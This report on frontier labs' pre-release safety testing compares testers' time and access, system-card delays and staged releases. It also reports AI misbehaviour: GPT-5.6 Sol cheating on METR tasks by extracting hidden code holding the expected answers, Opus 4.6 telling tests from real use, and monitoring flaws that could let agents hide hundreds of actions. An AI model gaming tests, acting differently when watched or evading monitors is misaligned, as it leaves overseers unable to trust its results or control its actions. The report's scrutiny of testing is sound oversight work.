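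To find out how dangerous a model could become if someone set out to misuse it, a lab can fine-tune it, which means training it further on specialised data such as biology, and then test the result. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the newspaper also reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the version released to customers.

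OpenAI answered that automation had sped up its tests and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also replied that no common standard requires fine-tuning. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that o3's outside testers had received the final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints.

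No one denies in these replies that testers had less time. Automation explains part of the change, since a lab can run a ready-made set of questions overnight, but it helps less when a tester has to invent an experiment. The comparison with GPT-4 is less reliable than it sounds, because the six months seem to cover the whole period of testing, whereas the "days" for o3 are the time one tester had. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, and did not state in the system card how long any of them had the model.

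*The Washington Post* had similarly reported in July 2024 that OpenAI cut its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks to about a week to keep to a launch date in May. But OpenAI's system card for the model describes more than 100 outside red teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) working on successive versions from early March to late June, about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May and six weeks after it. Both accounts can be true because they concern different tests. Red teamers can start on an unfinished model, but a lab needs something close to the final version to judge the worst it could do, so those tests fall in the last weeks, when a fixed launch date limits testing time most.

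OpenAI faced more direct pressure in December 2025, when it declared an internal "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported. According to The Verge, competition also led OpenAI to bring GPT-5.2 forward from later that month. The model came out on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. Even if The Verge was right, that doesn't establish that OpenAI cut its tests, because a company can also save time by leaving out features or polish. The list of evaluation reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has none for GPT-5.2 between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, so there is no METR testing window to compare with earlier ones.

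### The disclosed windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen, who blogs as miclchen, lists the testing windows that labs and testers had disclosed up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and Chen spot-checked and corrected it, so individual figures may be wrong. The table relies mainly on his list. Its last column gives each window in weekdays, excluding American public holidays, to make the entries easier to compare.

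| Model and release | Tester | Disclosed window | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruited from August 2022; time with the model not stated | Unknown |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Unknown |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside red teamers | From early March, continuing after launch | About 50 before launch |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September (12 days) | 8 |
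| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September (6 days) | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | About 5 |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access from 10 July | 15 to 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week; access from 22 September | 5 at most |
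| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | About 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2 to 3 days of red teaming | About 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week | About 5 |
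| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April (8 days) | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Unknown |

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from about a week for o1-preview and GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5, before falling back to two. It had at least 15 days with o3, the model in the *Financial Times* report. Other testers, including OpenAI's own staff, may well have had only days, and all of these periods were far shorter than the months that GPT-4o's red teamers had. But the sharpest drop came before 2025, and METR's access did not steadily decline after the report, since it got more time in the months that followed.

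Anthropic's record is less favourable. The UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. Anthropic described the Sonnet arrangement as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". Three releases in just over four months are too few to show a trend. CAISI had a week with each Opus model, so the UK institute's shorter access to Opus 4.6 may have had as much to do with its own staffing and schedule as with Anthropic rushing.

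Chen's list ends with GPT-5.5. After that, and through the second half of 2026, outsiders know more about what testers could access than about how many days they had. METR described its access to GPT-5.6 Sol in some detail but did not say how long it lasted. It published a report on Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model, so it must have had access before then.

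### Why the windows are hard to compare

The length of a testing period depends on whether it is measured by the tester's access or by its work. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and the model went on sale on 7 August. METR therefore had about three weeks before sharing results and four weeks before release. For o3, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days for METR's work, while METR wrote of three weeks. Comparing the longer figure for one model with the shorter figure for the next could suggest that testing time had fallen by a quarter or more when it had not changed.

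The version that testers receive also varies. METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, split its eight days with GPT-5.5 between two pre-release versions. A tester could learn less about the product from a month with an early checkpoint than from a week with the final one, especially if the lab adds safeguards late. The work differs too, since SecureBio can run biology tests it has already built, whereas METR has to watch a model work through software tasks that would take a person many hours. The size of the testing team also matters. Microsoft had more than 70 experts test GPT-5 for several weeks, although it is OpenAI's largest investor and so hardly counts as an outsider.

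The worst problem is missing data. Chen included a model only if somebody had disclosed how long a tester had it, so labs that gave outsiders no time are missing from the table instead of appearing as zeros. The table has one entry for Google and none for Meta or xAI. DeepSeek mentioned no safety tests in the system card for its V3.2 model in December 2025, although, as Transformer pointed out, it may have run some without reporting them. METR has evaluated several DeepSeek models, but without the company's involvement. If labs are more willing to disclose long testing windows than short ones, the published average could rise even while actual testing time fell.

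A fair comparison would keep to one tester and one lab. That leaves half a dozen testing windows for METR at OpenAI and three for the British institute at Anthropic, which is very little data for comparing contested and uncontested periods.

### The 20-day standard

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which labs can sign to show how they will meet the AI Act, describes at least 20 business days of testing time as appropriate for most systemic risks and most evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for "substantially novel systems".

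The standard of 20 business days equals four weeks. Among the windows of known length, only GPT-4o's clearly meets the standard. METR had access to GPT-5 for exactly 20 working days if its access lasted until the day before release, which isn't clear, but its work took about 15. Most of the other windows are between a quarter and a half of the standard, and the three days for Opus 4.6 are 15% of it.

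These shortfalls aren't necessarily breaches, because both documents date from 2025, after several of the releases in the table, and both leave room for exceptions. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, so Anthropic could argue that testers already knew most of the model. That argument is reasonable for a small update, but a lab that releases a slightly better model every two months could use it each time. After a year, the lab would be selling a very different model that no outsider had tested for four weeks.

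*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* explains that extra weeks let testers design methods for the particular model, find and fix faults in their own tests, and run them again. The lab has to spare staff to oversee the testers and may have to delay its launch. At the recent pace of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a four-week delay is equivalent to about 1.1 points, enough for a lab with a narrow lead to lose first place. The lab loses this ground only if testing holds up the release, so one that invites testers while it is still finishing the model loses much less.

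### How much testers can see

The depth of outside testers' access is a separate proxy for release caution. The most important factors are whether testers get a version of the model without safeguards, whether they can read its reasoning, what the lab tells them about its own tests and incidents, and whether they may publish their findings.

Outside testers, like a lab's own staff, need helpful-only versions because refusals can hide a model's knowledge. Access to the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can help them tell whether a model that does badly is incapable or holding back. OpenAI says it gave some of GPT-5's testers versions with fewer safeguards and let several organisations read the model's reasoning.

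Deeper access can help outside testers learn more about a model, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's internal risks. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in that setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) trusted none of its three estimates, which were about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those attempts discarded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes.

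METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, partly because OpenAI had shared more benchmark scores with it. METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed bad behaviour in internal use and reported it. Another two weeks with the same tasks would probably not have settled the matter, because the tasks themselves were the problem. The information from OpenAI partly made up for that, but it also made METR rely on the company it was supposed to check.

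The right to publish is the weakest part of most arrangements. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said that the teams were checking for trade secrets and that METR changed none of its conclusions. But it also said that OpenAI could legally have blocked findings about risk that depended on private information, and that readers should not mistake the exercise for robust oversight. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, anything a tester learns from an unreleased model is confidential until the company approves its publication in writing. Testers therefore need OpenAI's permission to publish a warning before release, when it would be most useful. Once the model is on sale, they may publish what they find with the public version.

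Some testers have worked under looser restrictions. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the argument about the risks of automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and one of its objections was that Anthropic had drawn too much from a survey with a small sample. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR reported more editorial independence than in its earlier work with labs. Neither exercise tested a particular release.

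In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for outside audits and placed the best practice of the time at the lowest level. At that level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and they can judge a particular system but not the company that runs it.

### Apollo's missing verdict on Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, decided that it didn't have enough evidence to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. The model launched on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo received the first checkpoint, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than those dates suggest. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take "a significant amount of time" to develop.

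The model's ability to recognise tests was probably a major reason for this. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often tell an evaluation from real use, even when it doesn't say so. Testers then have to build situations that the model mistakes for real work, and OpenAI's argument about automation doesn't apply much to that task.

Anthropic gave Apollo access to Opus 4.6 before release and reported that Apollo reached no verdict, which a less open lab might have left out. It still released the model on schedule. Its policy does not seem to have required it to wait, and nobody has shown that it went ahead because of a rival's plans. A simple count of outside testers would include Apollo without showing that it reached no verdict. The episode suggests that testers will learn less in a fixed number of days as models improve, so a lab that keeps its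 testing windows the same length may in effect be testing less.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

METR had tried working inside both leading labs before Amodei and Altman made their pledges in September 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

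The same two organisations each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building. The researchers found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive details, and the reviewers weren't allowed to disclose on their own where it had done so. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked the fixes.

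Anthropic has gone furthest since the pledges. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a finding, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

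Anthropic's other evaluators get much less access. SecureBio is on the lowest of three tiers, where it reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, also evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic pays Accenture for this work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted. The evaluators' open letter argued against that kind of commercial tie.

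The four organisations that signed up with OpenAI in November each have a narrower task. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and may set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will look for evidence that models work covertly against their developers. ITPro reported that Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to judge alignment. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz likened to contract work.

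The assessors will see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records that ordinary pre-release testers don't get. They won't see the company's internal Slack messages, and Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. NPR reported that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

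This restriction matters because staff often know where the problems are. An engineer may know that a manager ignored a warning or that a test was dropped to save a week, which a log of an agent's actions wouldn't show. Such evidence would be the most valuable kind for a study of release caution, and OpenAI's terms make it the hardest to publish.

METR's longest investigation at Anthropic suggests that outside testers with deep access can learn a lot, but that little of it may reach the public. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so readers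 have to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said that the investigation was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and began well before it, so it can't count as a result of the September pledge.

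The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explained that the investigation covered three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released. Anthropic's staff were already using its most capable internal model in their work. Testing that starts a week before launch is too late to catch dangers that arise during internal use, such as an agent escaping from a test environment inside the lab. Embedded evaluators could catch them, so Charnock and colleagues want the arrangement to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's first assessments also concern training and internal use. They may make the company safer without lengthening the tests of any particular release, so a study that measured only testing time before release would miss them.

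Rivalry also affects how deep testers' access goes, but for a different reason than it affects testing time. Extra days cost a lab sales, while deeper access exposes its secrets, which are worth most to a competitor close enough to use them. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and AI companies worry that evaluators could carry what they learn to a rival, according to CNA. A close race could therefore make labs protect their information more, even if they gave testers all the time they asked for.

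## When system cards are published

A system card's delay is the number of days from when the public can first use a model until the lab publishes a card with safety results for it. The count needs a few rules because labs release models in stages and revise their cards.

A system card's delay is counted from the day members of the public can first use the model, even if the lab calls it a preview or an experiment. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that sixty British lawmakers asked Google to define deployment this way. Access for a few chosen organisations doesn't count as public use, so a card published at that stage is treated as zero days late.

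The measured delay ends when the lab publishes the first card with safety results for that model. A promise to publish results doesn't count, and neither does a card that contains only capability scores. If the lab later adds another kind of result, such as tests of whether the model could help build weapons, the addition gets its own date and the first date stays the same.

A model that never gets a system card stays in the data with an open-ended delay. Suppose a lab releases four models, publishes two cards on release day and one 22 days later, and never publishes the fourth. The average delay is about 7 days if the fourth model is left out and 5.5 days if its delay is counted as zero. Either way, the lab looks better than if it had published the fourth card after a long delay. The share of models that had a card on release day, here half, avoids this problem.

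### Gemini 2.5 Pro under the rules

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google told reporters on 2 April that a model card was "forthcoming", but had not published one a week later. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (Google, 2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the experimental release. It would count as early if measured from the general release, which Google was still preparing.

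The first version was six pages long and reported automated checks of whether the model broke Google's content rules, but it left the tests for dangerous capabilities to a report "coming soon". Those results were in the card by 9 May, at most 45 days after the model's public release. That version said the model had reached none of the capability levels that Google's safety framework treats as critical. However, the model had reached an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Google was preparing more frequent tests in response. Google published only its internal findings on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, although it also uses outside testers.

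Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the think tank Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested two explanations for the gaps in the first card. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or it might have finished them and decided to withhold the results until all users had the model (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

A third possibility is that Google released Gemini 2.5 before testing it for dangerous capabilities, without breaking its own rules. In its May card, Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level, and that it runs these tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability. When Google assured reporters that it had tested the model before release, it mentioned development and "assurance" evaluations but not dangerous-capability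 tests. The 22-day delay is consistent with all three explanations, which differ greatly in how much care Google took.

### Late, missing and punctual cards

The table applies the rules to releases with known or closely bounded dates, and to OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports.

| Model | First public access | Card with safety results | Delay in days | Lab's explanation |
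|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | Early February 2025 | Weeks later | Not exact | – |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | A preview, with a fuller report to follow |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned | Open-ended | Not a frontier model |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | – |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | After 17 July, by 20 August 2025 | 9 to 42 | None given |
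| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 0 | – |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 | – |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 | – |

The table has no 2025 release from Anthropic. However, the reporters who listed late, missing or thin cards that year named models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, but none from Anthropic. This suggests that Anthropic's cards were on time, though journalists have little reason to write about a card only a day or two late.

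Google defended itself by saying the model was a preview. According to Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. But Google had also made this model widely available to American college students and advertised the model's lead on common benchmarks. Users face the same risks from a preview as from a finished product with the same abilities and safeguards.

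OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to AllSides' (2025) summary of a TechCrunch article. OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. That is a sensible reason to test a model less, since a weaker model is less likely to create a new danger. But Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which it had judged to be below its danger thresholds, so GPT-4o's results couldn't show that GPT-4.1 was below them too. When OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it had a website with safety scores for its models, including GPT-4.1, according to VentureBeat. Those scores gave users some of the information a system card would have, but publishing them doesn't count as publishing a card.

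xAI, the company now also known as SpaceXAI, did not answer questions about whether a card for Grok 4 existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and wondered whether the tests would have shown a need for more safeguards.

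xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) partly answers that question. On the text questions of a test about solving problems in virology experiments, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71%, depending on the version, while human experts scored 22.1%. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and said it had installed filters against requests for help with biological weapons. The card has a "last updated" date of 20 August, so an earlier version may have come out sooner, but not before mid-July.

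The card also describes the versions on sale in August, which may have differed from the launch version. xAI had changed Grok 4's instructions after users noticed it looking up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. According to the card, much of the model's good behaviour is due to such instructions, so the results can't show how safe it was when it launched on 9 July. Readers of a late card can miss this kind of change even if every number in it is correct. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers, found in its own tests that it was less aligned than the other models in the same service.

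### Rivals' launches or the labs' own habits

Of the late system cards, Gemini 2.5 Pro's is the easiest to blame on competition. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* noted that the model arrived shortly after GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and beat them on most benchmarks. Epoch AI counts Google as the record holder from 31 March until 16 April, when OpenAI released o3. Google published its card that same day, so if it had waited for the card before releasing the model, it would never have held the record.

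Google may not have known when o3 was coming, so this doesn't prove that it skipped the card to get ahead. Google had also been behind when it prepared the release, so the case fits both the view that trailing labs take less care and the view that close competition makes all labs careless. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies felt more pressure to be first than they used to, and that safety standards were falling across the industry.

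OpenAI's releases in the same week are harder to explain by rivalry. GPT-4.1 went on sale on a Monday without a system card, and o3 and o4-mini followed on Wednesday with one. The competition hardly changed in two days, and o3 was the more valuable launch, so haste should have affected its card more. OpenAI's distinction between frontier models and others explains the difference better, and it also meant that o3 got the more demanding review. OpenAI reported in the card that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and found neither model above the "High" threshold for any of the tracked dangers.

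Grok 4 could support either explanation. It came within about 0.6 points of OpenAI's record by Epoch's scores, so xAI had reason to hurry. But Nolan wrote that xAI had also released earlier versions of Grok without public safety reports, which makes the missing card look like a company habit.

Under the three-point rule for parity, three of the four late or missing cards belong to models released while the leading labs were nearly level. The exception is Deep Research, which was released when OpenAI had a clear lead over its American rivals. But the labs were at parity for 57% of 2025, so at least three of the four cases would fall in parity periods about 42% of the time even if lateness had nothing to do with closeness. Four cases are too few to show that late or missing cards cluster in those periods. Journalists may also look harder for missing cards when a model has just taken the lead.

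Labs can also change their habits. After Grok 4, xAI (2025) published a card for its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in August. It then published the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September, the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April. The dates on these cards don't show that each came out with its model, but xAI no longer left its models without a card. Its rivals did not become noticeably weaker in the autumn of 2025, so public criticism or new legal duties are more likely reasons for the change.

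### Why a prompt card can be thin

If tests won't finish by the planned launch date, a lab can delay the launch, publish the card late, or publish it on time without the missing results. The last option gives a delay of zero, the same as for a lab that finished all its tests, so a measure of delay alone would reward a lab for writing less. In April 2025, critics faulted Meta's Llama 4 card for its brevity and lack of detail.

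Some labs also use system cards to inform customers. xAI states that the primary purpose of its Grok 4.5 card is to detail the model's capabilities and so help customers decide where it is useful. Publishing such a card ends the reporting delay only if the card also contains safety results. It makes sense to record separate dates for content-safety checks, dangerous-capability tests and outside testers' findings. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the content-safety results took 22 days to appear, the dangerous-capability results took up to 45 days, and outside testers' findings on biological risks were still missing in May.

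Several studies have compared the content of system cards. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reviewed the cards for GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4. They found that OpenAI's had the most extensive safety evaluations and Anthropic's had the most detailed reporting on the whole system. They then had three language models vote on how completely the public documents for 50 AI models covered a list of topics. xAI was among the highest-scoring developers, at about 80%, while most scored below 60%.

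xAI's high score shows how little completeness has to do with punctuality. The scoring scheme gives half a point out of 100 for stating a model's release date and nothing for publishing on time. The scores also depend on whether the information exists, not on whether the tests were good. Mamirov and colleagues blame competition for part of the gaps, because documents take staff time and can reveal trade secrets, but they did not test that explanation.

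In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models. They scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (an evaluation described in enough detail to understand) on seven subjects, such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for evaluations by third parties. Google's average of 1.30 was the highest of the 16 developers in the main comparison, even though it published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. The scores don't cover tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, which fill much of a frontier lab's card.

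The average fell from 0.69 for models released in early 2024 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, when the leading labs were close, and recovered to 0.66 in the third quarter. Each quarter covers a different mix of companies, many of them nowhere near the frontier, so the drop may not be an effect of competition, though it looks like one. Interviews with developers suggest other causes. One developer said companies had stopped reporting environmental impact because they don't want to look bad, and another said they downplay bias in the current political climate.

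Reports that developers published after a release tended to be fuller than those that came with it. For example, GPT-3.5 came out with no report, and OpenAI published fairness results about a year and a half later. Reuel and colleagues call the finding preliminary because it rests on 191 entries, 13% of those from developers. It also doesn't show that waiting improves a card, because companies usually publish again only when they have something to add, and the comparison leaves out those that published nothing more. A full report that arrives after people have adopted a model also does little to help them decide whether to use it.

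Detailed results can still be impossible to check. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected more than 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than 5% about half the time. So even when a system card is published on time, the lab's figure is often the only one available, and a second tester might well get a different one.

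### When publication became compulsory

Until 2025, labs published cards mainly under voluntary pledges. In 2023, Google and OpenAI promised the White House that they would report on major models more powerful than any before them. xAI hadn't made that promise, but in 2024 all three companies joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul, which included disclosing capabilities and risk assessments. Neither pledge set a deadline in days, so Google could call accusations that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

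The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Labs that sign the Code of Practice give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains. They also send the Office reports on individual models, and they publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks. The rules can therefore require a lab to write a safety report on time without requiring it to publish a system card.

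California's SB 53 affects the measure more directly. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. A system card can serve as the report. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must publish their safety frameworks too, and face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), updated two days before the law took effect, says that it complies.

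Publishing a system card on release day was closer to a choice in 2025, but from 2026 it may show only that a large lab obeyed the law. One developer told Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues that companies often run social-impact evaluations only if doing so helps sales "or if regulation forces us". So the three cards published on time in the autumn of 2026 are weak evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI stayed careful under pressure.

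Labs still have some room to argue about timing. SB 53 doesn't count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as deployment, so a lab might claim that an experimental preview is exempt, though that would be hard to defend for a model that millions of people can use. OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1, that it wasn't a frontier model, would depend on training compute, because the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of whether the same company has a better one. The law also lets labs decide how much detail to include in their summaries. For releases since January 2026, a comparison of close races with those that have a clear leader should therefore look at which results were in the card on the first day.

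## Staged releases and models held back

California's SB 53 sets a deadline for large labs to publish safety results, but lets them decide when to release a model and to whom. A lab loses sales from the first day it holds a model back, so doing so voluntarily should be a better sign of caution than publishing a system card on time.

Access to a model has four levels. At the first, the model is withheld, and nobody outside the lab can use it. At the second, the lab opens it to selected partners, such as security firms or research groups. At the third, anyone can use it, but the lab blocks some functions or keeps them for vetted customers. At the fourth, general access, anyone can use all its functions, apart from the ordinary refusals that every lab builds in. One model can be at two levels at once, as the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 is.

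A model may stay in limited release because the lab judged it dangerous, because a government intervened, or because the lab lacks the computing power to serve more customers. Only the first reason is evidence of the lab's caution. A shortage is hard to detect, since a lab would rather call a delay careful than admit that it is short of chips. The type of restriction can help distinguish a shortage from caution. A lab without enough chips has reason to limit how many people use a model, but blocking one kind of use, such as cyberattacks, saves little computing power. A small partner programme could result from either caution or a shortage.

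The table places the main cases on this scale. Gaps are in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and compare released models only.

| Model | Step | Who decided | Main reason | Nearest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | Withheld for about six months | Anthropic | Doubts about safety; fear of starting a race | No similar chatbot until ChatGPT, about three months in |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Withheld for almost a week | Anthropic | Possible help with biological weapons | OpenAI more than 6 points ahead |
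| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected partners | Anthropic | Cyber risk | OpenAI at least 2.6 points ahead |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, summer 2026 | Suspended for several weeks | US government | Export controls | OpenAI 0.8 points behind |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Selected partners, then public | US government | Capabilities like those of the suspended models | Anthropic narrowly ahead |
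| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Selected partners, then restricted functions | OpenAI | Cyber risk | Anthropic about 2 points behind |
| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 | Restricted early access | Google | Unclear | OpenAI about 10 points above Google's earlier models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Withheld | OpenAI | Unauthorised behaviour | Anthropic about 2 points behind |
| Anthropic's next frontier models, from 30 November 2026 | No general release | Anthropic | Detection of misuse not good enough | OpenAI level |

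### From the first Claude to Mythos

Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, chose to run more safety tests instead of launching it, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the whole delay was roughly six months. He said Anthropic wasn't sure how safe such a new technology was and didn't want to be the company that started a race.

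Until ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic had no similar product to compete with, so waiting seemed to risk little. After that, the race had already begun, so fear of starting one could no longer justify a delay. Doubts about safety could still justify a delay, but so could the ordinary work of preparing a small company's first product. TIME estimates that the decision to wait cost Anthropic billions of dollars, though nobody can know whether a start-up of that size would have matched ChatGPT's success. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

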